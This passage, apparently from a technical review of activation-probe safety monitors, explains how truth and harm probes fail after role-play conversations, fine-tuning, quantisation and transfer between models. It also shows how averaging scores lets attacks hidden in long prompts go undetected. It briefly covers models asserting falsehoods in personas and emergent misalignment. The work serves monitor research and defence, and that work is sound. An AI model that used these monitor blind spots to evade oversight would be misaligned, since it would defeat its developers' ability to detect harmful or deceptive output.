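| Do bones heal without crystals? | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The margin is 3 + 4 = 7 before the conversation and −3 − 1 = −4 after it. The negative margin means the false answers now score higher overall. Because the margin is a sum, a few strong reversals can outweigh many small differences in the right direction. The margin also doesn't show where the scores lie relative to a threshold. After the conversation, a threshold of zero would label both answers to the second question as factual.

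### Opposite day

In their simplest test, Lampinen and colleagues used a script of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The other two are examples, in one of which the model confirms that the Earth is larger than the sun. The researchers then scored science questions they hadn't used for training. The first exchange greatly weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the next two reversed it. A direction for ethical answers, built in the same way, also reversed. They found the same pattern, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

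This suggests that the direction represented the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the factual one. The two are the same for ordinary questions, so training on those questions could not separate them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the general questions, with labels based on the real facts in both. They used this more robust direction in the experiments on longer conversations.

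*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same ambiguity. A probe trained only on contexts where the model complied could not distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one. Training on mixed contexts gave an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, so the activations had encoded the truth linearly all along. However, the mixed training set was also larger, and the result has not yet been repeated on other tasks.

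### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen and colleagues next tested the new direction on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's replies, though it hadn't. They then scored general questions and questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

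The margin stayed roughly the same for the general questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, even though the direction had been robust to opposite day. The right answers about consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason the researchers included the conversation about chakras.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share it answered correctly.

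| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, and continued through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to it. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies.

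A false claim in the text isn't enough to cause the reversal. In another test, the user asked for a story and the model provided one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious changed them more, but much less than the conversations did. This suggests the effect depends on the claims being presented as true in the model's own turns, though two stories are weak evidence.

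Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma along a different direction, one that predicts a "yes" just before the model answers. Adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "yes", as intended, both without a conversation and after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, it pushed Gemma towards "no". A steering test that succeeds in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The researchers read the factuality direction only after Gemma had answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether that direction itself influences Gemma's answers.

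### A change of role or a change of belief?

These reversals may occur because the direction tracks what the model would assert in its current role, or because the conversation changes what the model represents as true.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the first explanation. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the factuality scores switched back and forth as the model took each side. In another test, they added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin a long way back towards the correct answers, though it didn't become positive. A lasting change in the model's knowledge should not come and go this quickly.

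Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of giving a model a persona, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. They trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements and tested them on falsehoods the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

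A persona prompt left these falsehoods close to other false statements on the same topics. Training sometimes had a larger effect, and the table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B after three kinds of training. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that arises from training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice. The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

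| Training | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in the persona's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift in the last row is for falsehoods that deny atrocities or endorse the people responsible, not for historical beliefs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the model in the first row plays a role without much change to its representation of truth, while in the last row the model's representation has shifted as well. Both explanations can therefore be correct, for different causes.

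The two studies' results still differ on the effect of prompts. A conversation reversed the scores in Gemma, while a persona prompt barely moved them in Llama. Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, but found similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The difference might come from the models or from the length of the conversations. Testing both methods on the same conversations would help settle this.

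The probe may also respond to plausibility. The historical falsehoods already scored about 0.38 in the original model, well above the average false statement, and training on the persona's answers raised their score by only 0.05, to 0.43.

### What a truthfulness monitor would miss

A developer might use the factuality direction to interrupt a model when it says something false. After the chakras conversation, this monitor would tend to miss false claims about chakras and flag true ones. The model has also started to give false answers by then, so the monitor would fail when the developer most needs it. Multiplying the score by −1 wouldn't help, because the scores for general facts keep their original sign in the same conversation.

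More varied training data can help. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on personas that assert falsehoods. A standard truth probe scored 0.63, close to chance. Reading the activation at the end of the model's turn instead of the end of the statement raised this to 0.90, but the probe still scored only 0.16 on a test for a confound with compliance. Adding questions that force the model to give the opposite answer to the training data made the probe more robust on both tests. But Lampinen and colleagues found reversals even after similar training, so this doesn't work in every case. Developers have to test a monitor on the kinds of role-play that will occur when it is in use.

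Another option is to copy a claim out of the conversation and score it in an empty context, where the factuality direction worked well. This would require running the model again for each claim, and it could detect only whether the claim is false, not whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. It would also fail for claims whose meaning depends on the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues studied yes/no answers in a small number of conversations, with directions for factuality and ethics. They didn't test a deployed harm monitor or measure error rates on real traffic. A direction for harmful content might be more stable, since instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whichever role the model is playing. Guan and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless answers well even when the prompts were designed to get around a model's safety training. But the ethics direction reversed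 on opposite day, which is a reason to test harm monitors in role-play too.

### When a new threshold is enough

Some changes shift all scores by a similar amount, which a new threshold can correct. Others change the direction that separates the classes, so the monitor needs new weights. The table shows both cases for an invented probe with the direction (1, 0) and a threshold of zero.

| Effect of the change | Harmful text | Harmless text | Old probe's scores | Repair |
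|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) | 4 and −4 | None |
| All activations shift | (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 10 and 2 | New threshold, such as 6 |
| The concept moves to another direction | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | 0 and 0 | New probe |
| The distinction disappears | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | Another layer or monitor |

A developer can use AUROC to decide whether to set a new threshold or train a new probe. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if it stays high while the false positive rate changes, a new threshold is enough. If AUROC falls, no threshold can restore it. Setting a threshold to control the false positive rate is much easier than training a new probe, because it requires only harmless conversations, while training requires harmful examples as well.

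A change of format can shift a probe's scores or stop the probe from working, depending on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to statements in Llama-3.3-70B's chat format. At layer 56, the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, and the main change was a shift in its scores. At layers 24 to 30, probes trained the same way did no better than chance. A developer who had used plain statements to choose one of those layers would have needed a new probe or a different layer.

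### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Companies often modify a model after they have built a monitor for it. They may quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation, or fine-tune it, which changes what it has learned. Fine-tuning is often done with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. QLoRA does the same with a quantised model.

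In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan used six layers and five training samples for each probe, which gave 2,520 combinations to test.

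| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and it seems to preserve most of the activations' structure too. Merging the LoRA weights into the model instead of running them separately made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights rather than from how the company serves the model.

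Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for the fourth monitor. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes read. But safety fine-tuning left the probes for unsafe requests and their safe lookalikes comparatively stable, so the topic of the fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict which probes will fail.

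Small losses in AUROC can hide larger ones at a strict threshold. The AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. (Duan generated these high-stakes texts from templates, so the exact figures may not apply to real traffic.)

The benchmark mostly tests probes that read prompts. In a smaller check of twelve combinations, probes that read the model's responses lost 0.082, while probes that read prompts lost 0.030. If larger tests confirm this, output monitors will need checking even more often.

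### Repairing an outdated probe

Fine-tuning usually moved the signal without destroying it. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Another repair takes less work because it needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one, and then applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the typical results were much better. For example, the probes for personal information had started with an AUROC of about 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861.

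This repair can restore the old reading of an activation, but it can't undo a change in what the model represents. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction by about 55 degrees (a cosine of 0.58), so they trained a new probe for the altered model. But the new probe gave harmful falsehoods higher truth scores than the original model's probe had. A developer who suspects such a change should test the repaired monitor on statements whose labels don't come from the model.

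Probes should therefore be retested by default after fine-tuning. Duan also trained a predictor of which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a warning signal that needs no labels or probe. It compares the distances between texts' representations in the original model with those in the updated one. On this measure, 8-bit quantisation changed representations by 0.7%, 4-bit quantisation by 3.6%, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant by 25% on average. The measure gave a false alarm in 6.5% of cases where accuracy had hardly changed. It describes the representation as a whole, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a particular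 direction still works.

### Rounding errors

A probe's score can change even when the text and the weights stay the same, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on how many texts the model processes at once (the batch size), which varies with demand.

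In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them with different batch sizes and number formats. The probes, some linear and some small neural networks, classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

For probes at the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size shifted the activations by about 1%, rarely enough to move a score across the threshold.

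The effect is larger once the model writes an answer. At each step, the model chooses among many tokens, and the top two can be nearly tied. With bfloat16, a different batch size changed the first token of 2.1% of answers and the twentieth token of 25%. The table shows how often a probe's verdict differed between two runs, for all the pairs of settings that Khatri compared.

| Position of the probe | All texts | Texts where the runs' tokens matched | Texts where they differed |
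|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most changed verdicts therefore came from different text, not from rounding in the probe's input. A different verdict on a different answer isn't necessarily an error. Most of these changes didn't show up in overall accuracy because they went in both directions and cancelled out. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 points and AUROC by at most 0.05 points.

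So rounding alone is no reason to replace a probe. But sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, and the results may be worse for a safety monitor with a strict threshold and many borderline cases. If an output monitor's verdicts must be reproducible, Khatri recommends using software that gives the same result for every batch size, or reprocessing the finished text under fixed settings.

Running Gemma-3-4B in the 16-bit format float16 failed completely because some activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and later layers produced invalid values. In standard computer arithmetic, an invalid value never counts as above a threshold, so a monitor that checks for scores above one would never raise an alarm. The model's output was also invalid, so the failure is hard to overlook, but a monitor should still treat an invalid score as an error.

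### Moving a probe to another model

A probe's weights normally can't be used on a different model. The models' activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the same entry can mean different things in each model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models' activations have 4,096 entries, but the probes did no better than chance.

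One alternative to using a text's coordinates is to describe the text by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text as (2, 1). The text is about 27 degrees from the first anchor and 63 degrees from the second. Suppose another model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the text at (−1, 2). All the coordinates are different, but the angles are the same. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the angles can therefore give the same score in both models.

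The method works only to the extent that models arrange texts similarly, because real models don't differ by a simple rotation. Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors and computed each angle from the activations of all layers together, so they didn't have to match layers between models. A developer only has to run the anchors through a new model to use the probe on it, without any labels. The resulting monitor isn't strictly linear, since an angle isn't a weighted sum of an activation's entries.

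For each new model, the researchers chose the source probe that had worked best on their other models. The table compares these transferred probes with anchor-based probes trained on the new model. For the two safety collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, the task was to predict whether another model, Llama Guard, would label an answer unsafe.

| Task | AUROC of a probe trained on the same model | AUROC of a transferred probe |
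|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Transfer was less reliable for models outside the original group. On BeaverTails, the AUROC fell to 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, though these models gave so few unsafe answers that the estimates are imprecise. On the maths task, a transferred probe was close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B (0.524), while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. A developer without labeled examples from the new model would have no direct way to notice such a failure.

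The method may also help when the same model is updated. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), while anchor-based probes that combined several layers lost 0.1 to 4. Part of this advantage may come from combining layers. On the larger model, single-layer anchor-based probes did worse than ordinary probes, and Bakker and Louizos didn't report results for an ordinary probe that combines the same layers.

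A transferred probe should get a new threshold even if its AUROC is high, because AUROC doesn't show whether the old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate. Accuracy at strict thresholds also drops more than AUROC does. In a related safety test with a small nonlinear probe, transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840 and the share of cases caught at a 10% false positive rate from 82% to 61%. Bakker and Louizos didn't report results at the much lower false positive rates that a monitor of ordinary traffic needs. A transferred probe could serve as a temporary monitor for a new model while the developer collects labeled examples to train and test a probe for that model.

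## Why do linear monitors miss harm in long texts?

Combining a probe's token scores into one verdict gets harder as texts get longer. Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens, while using the highest score makes false alarms more likely, since any one of thousands of harmless tokens can trigger one. In a Google DeepMind study from January 2026, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts.

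### Dilution and repeated testing

A monitor that averages its scores over every token can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and score +8 each, and the other 990 score −1 each. The average is (10 × 8 − 990 × 1)/1,000 = −0.91, so a monitor with a threshold of zero misses the text. A monitor that used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would score the text +8 and flag it. With these scores, the average over the whole text is above zero only if there are fewer than 80 harmless tokens, which is about a paragraph.

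Even a single sentence can weaken the signal. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe could give a high-stakes request a lower score when it was embedded in a low-stakes one. In their example, a user asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, then for instructions for harassing people on the streets.

A monitor can avoid dilution by scoring short windows of text and raising an alarm if any window scores high. But suppose each window of a harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. With 100,000 windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

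1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

If each window independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, a text with a million windows has a 63% chance of at least one. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1% for texts with 100,000 windows, the rate for each window would have to be about one in 100 million.

Real windows aren't independent, because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. False alarms therefore tend to come in clusters, and there are fewer separate chances for a false alarm than there are windows. False alarms also concentrate in certain texts, such as a long manual on computer security. The calculation shows why length matters, but it can't predict the error rate of a real monitor.

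Some monitors accumulate risk explicitly. The detector in *TRACE* (2026), a small recurrent network rather than a linear probe, gives each token a value q between 0 and 1 and computes the risk so far as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ). The risk can never fall as the answer continues. If q were 0.0001 for every token of a harmless answer, the risk would reach 9.5% after 1,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000.

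### Rules for combining scores

In the formulas below, zⱼ is the probe's score for token j, and the text has n tokens.

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)/n |
| Maximum | The highest zⱼ |
| Rolling window | The highest average of any k consecutive scores |
| Exponential moving average | The highest Eₜ, where Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Attention | a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ |

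The exponential moving average gives the newest token a weight of α and multiplies the weight of every earlier token by 1 − α at each step. With α = 0.5, the last four tokens account for 94% of the total weight.

In the attention rule, vⱼ = v·xⱼ is the token's score and aⱼ is its weight, which depends on a second learned direction, q:

aⱼ = e^(q·xⱼ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

The weights add up to 1, so this rule is an average too, but one that can favour the tokens that matter.

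The next table applies each rule to three invented texts. The two harmful texts each contain the ten tokens that score +8, and the harmless text contains one stray +8 token. All other tokens score −1. The rolling window covers ten tokens, α is 0.5, and the attention rule gives each +8 token 400 times the weight of a −1 token.

| Rule | Harmful, 1,000 tokens | Harmful, 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless, 1,000 tokens |
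|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.91 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rolling window | 8 | 8 | −0.1 |
| Exponential moving average | 7.99 | 7.99 | 3.5 |
| Attention | 6.21 | −0.96 | 1.57 |

With a threshold of zero, only the rolling window classifies all three correctly. It works here because the harmful tokens are next to each other. If they were spread evenly through the text, each window would contain at most one, and the rule would miss them.

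An attention probe that detects harm among 1,000 tokens misses it among a million because the tiny weights on harmless tokens add up. Beyond about 32,000 harmless tokens, their combined weight exceeds that of the harmful ones. Training only on short texts does not push the probe to learn weights extreme enough for long ones.

### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from the layer halfway through the model. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training examples were single short prompts, because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training.

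They then tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt. The harmless ones were ordinary short prompts, short questions about security, multi-turn conversations about security, and long coding prompts. The attacks were short prompts, conversations that gradually turned malicious, long prompts, and two sets of prompts reworded to get past safeguards. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The long attacks were similar but included a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

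The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate short prompts by minimising the weighted error

(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each e is the error rate on one kind of prompt. The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The last column of the table gives the weighted error over the test prompts.

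| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
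| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 14.75% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 13.11% | 2.21% |

The two linear probes make opposite errors, as the invented texts suggest. Averaging almost never flags a long prompt, harmful or not. The exponential moving average catches nearly all long attacks, but it would also flag more than one in eight long coding prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. (The published rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 of them. Even so, 46 false alarms out of 61 is far too many.)

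Dilution can also occur in texts shorter than a million tokens. The mean probe also missed 63.32% of the attacks that developed over several turns, while the exponential moving average missed 5.41%.

The weighted error hides these failures because it counts false alarms on ordinary traffic so heavily that the mean probe scores better than the exponential moving average. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a lower weight on missed attacks, the mean probe missed every long attack.

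The attention probe in this study passes each activation through two nonlinear layers before scoring it, but still missed 87.88% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the miss rate to 1.34%, but training then took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe did almost as well after training on short prompts only. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest result.

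Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. The final design relies on extreme scores instead of averaging. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts, although the search had used some long prompts to compare designs. They couldn't establish whether it was better than the rolling attention probe, but both clearly beat the linear probes.

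Text monitors also miss attacks in long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to classify the same texts, missed more than half of the long attacks. The larger Flash model had the lowest weighted error of all the monitors, but the rolling attention probe missed fewer long attacks and costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone. The probe classifies a prompt when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. The paper gives Flash's share of the prompts as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and reports a cost roughly a fiftieth of that of running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

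The study tested these probes only on prompts, so it doesn't show how well the same rules would work on a model's unfinished answer.

### Is aggregation or linear encoding to blame?

A linear probe might miss long attacks because the activations no longer encode the harm linearly, or because the rule for combining the probe's scores loses the signal. The Gemini results suggest that the combining rule is a large part of the problem.

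The exponential moving average probe and the mean probe are both trained with the mean rule, and only the rule used after training differs. Their final weights may differ somewhat because the researchers picked the best of 100 training runs separately for each rule. The exponential moving average rule flagged 98.27% of the attacks and 13.55% of the harmless prompts. It would have flagged both equally often if the linear scores had lost all information about attacks in long prompts, so a direction learned from short prompts still carried a signal in prompts of up to a million tokens.

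Nonlinear scores had the same problem. When the researchers replaced the weighted average with a maximum in a probe trained with attention, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to zero, but the share of long harmless prompts it flagged rose from zero to 43.97%. Adding nonlinear layers doesn't prevent either error if the choice of average or maximum is wrong for the length of the text.

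Some of the false alarms may come from the threshold. The researchers chose it on short prompts, but the highest of a million values tends to be higher than the highest of a thousand. A separate threshold for long prompts might reduce the 13.55%, though the monitor would then miss more attacks.

However, adjusting the threshold for length is unlikely to fix the 75.41% false positive rate. The long harmless prompts contained ordinary coding requests, so a probe could tell them from attacks by detecting the subject of hacking. Harmless conversations about security share that subject, and their high false positive rate suggests that the linear scores responded partly to it instead of to malicious intent. If so, a better aggregation rule might only reduce the effects of this confound.

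The study can't completely separate the two causes. The rolling attention probe flags far fewer harmless prompts than the linear probe with the exponential moving average, but it misses slightly more of the long attacks (3.03% versus 1.73%) and many more of those that develop over several turns (26.25% versus 5.41%). We can't attribute its lower weighted error to the aggregation rule alone, because the probe also has nonlinear layers, ten sets of attention weights and a longer window. The study doesn't test a linear probe with the same ten-token windows, which would isolate the effect of the nonlinear layers.

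The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On a separate collection of public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. A well-trained linear probe would therefore probably have done better in the Gemini study.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

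Monitoring an answer during generation also creates a labeling problem. Developers usually label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the monitor has to classify the answer at every token, and most harmful answers begin harmlessly. In *Kelp* (2025), a language model located the first harmful word in each harmful response, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of responses.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why this matters for training. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but one turns harmful later. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations for the opening are identical in both. Ordinary training labels the opening harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The probe can do no better than give the opening a 50% probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

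Their remedy, which they used for Anthropic's probe, has two parts. One is to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that a single high token can't dominate. The other is to give more weight in training to the windows that look most suspicious. If sₜ is the average score of the window ending at token t, the weight of that window is

weight = e^(sₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over all windows)

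and the loss, the total penalty that training tries to minimise, is the weighted sum of the usual logistic regression penalties. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. The researchers set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has three windows that score −4, −4 and 3, with weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 respectively. The table compares the loss under these weights with the loss under equal weights.

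| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for giving low scores to the first two windows, even if those windows are harmless. Anthropic's weights make this penalty very small because the probe has found the harm in the third window. If the exchange is harmless, the third window is a false alarm, and Anthropic's weights roughly triple the penalty for it compared with equal weights. This weighting suits a monitor that stops an answer at the first alarm.

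The probe still incurs the penalty if it scores every window low, because the weights always add up to 1. If all three windows of a harmful exchange scored −4, the loss would be 4.02.

In deployment, the system replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe with attention needs almost as little memory, because it can store just a running average and the total of the weights so far.

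Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately on attempts to obtain weapons information. The probe with neither change missed the most attempts. Each change helped, and the two together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. The probe was linear in every version, so these gains came from how it combined scores and learned from the labels. But the test texts had at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show whether the method works on prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

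*SentGuard* (2026) evaluates live monitors with a streaming false positive rate, which counts a harmless answer as wrongly flagged if the monitor flags it after any sentence.

### When a few tokens dominate

Giving more weight to the most suspicious windows can make a probe too sensitive to technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that such probes often flag harmless expert discussions of biology, even though earlier training data included many harmless biology texts. They blame the training objective as well as the data.

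In one study, researchers kept the probe linear but replaced the softmax weighting with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so a harmful exchange needs eight high-scoring windows instead of one to be caught. They also penalized uneven scores in harmless exchanges to discourage isolated peaks. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of harmful exchanges caught was 35.55% higher in relative terms than with strong existing probes for live monitoring, a gain that would raise a 40% detection rate to about 54%. This is further evidence that a linear probe's errors depend heavily on how its scores are aggregated.

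The windows overlap, so one token with an extreme score raises 16 of them and could account for all eight. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence is spread across the text, and the added penalty may explain part of the result.

The gain also depended on the task. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets, He and colleagues' method improved on Anthropic's by only 0.3 to 1.1 points of AUROC on the logarithmic scale, and the strongest other probe beat their method by up to 1.4 points. Texts in those datasets averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges.

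Bakker and Louizos found that learned weights can make long texts harder to monitor. When they added attention to their anchor-based probes, it did about as well as a simple average on short answers but substantially worse on longer ones. Attention did about as well as averaging when the probes used ordinary activations from the same model, so the problem came from combining attention with the anchor-based method.

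Averaging can work better than taking the maximum. When McKenzie and colleagues compared methods on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, the mean, attention and a similar softmax-weighted average beat both the maximum and a rolling window of 40 tokens. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while the maximum reflects only the highest-scoring part. The maximum and the rolling window did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words determined the stakes there.

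## Do nonlinear probes detect what linear probes miss?

Nonlinear probes can detect some relations between concepts that no linear probe can, such as a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what its output states. But on the main test of harmful prompts, the best nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most about one point.

### Belief and assertion

Suppose one direction in a model's activations records whether the model holds a claim true (+1) or false (−1), and another records whether it asserts the claim (+1) or denies it (−1). A lie is then a mismatch between the two. The two kinds of mismatch lie at opposite corners of a square and the two kinds of match at the other corners, which is the arrangement that no linear probe can separate. (If we write the four conditions on the probe's score as inequalities and add them up, everything cancels and leaves 0 > 0.)

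Multiplying the two projections solves the problem, since the product is −1 for every mismatch and +1 for every match. A multilayer probe, which is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), can solve it too. It computes several weighted sums, replaces negative ones with zero and adds up the results. Here it needs only two sums, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂.

| Case | Activation | Product x₁x₂ | Multilayer probe |
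|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Sincere denial | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| False assertion | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| False denial | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

As with the days of the week, a developer who can label the two kinds of lie separately could also use two linear probes, one for each kind, because each kind occupies only one corner of the square.

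### When the model has already combined the concepts

A linear probe can succeed if the model itself computes the mismatch and stores it along a third direction. The activation for a false assertion would be (−1, 1, −1), where the last entry is the product of the first two, and the probe could read that entry.

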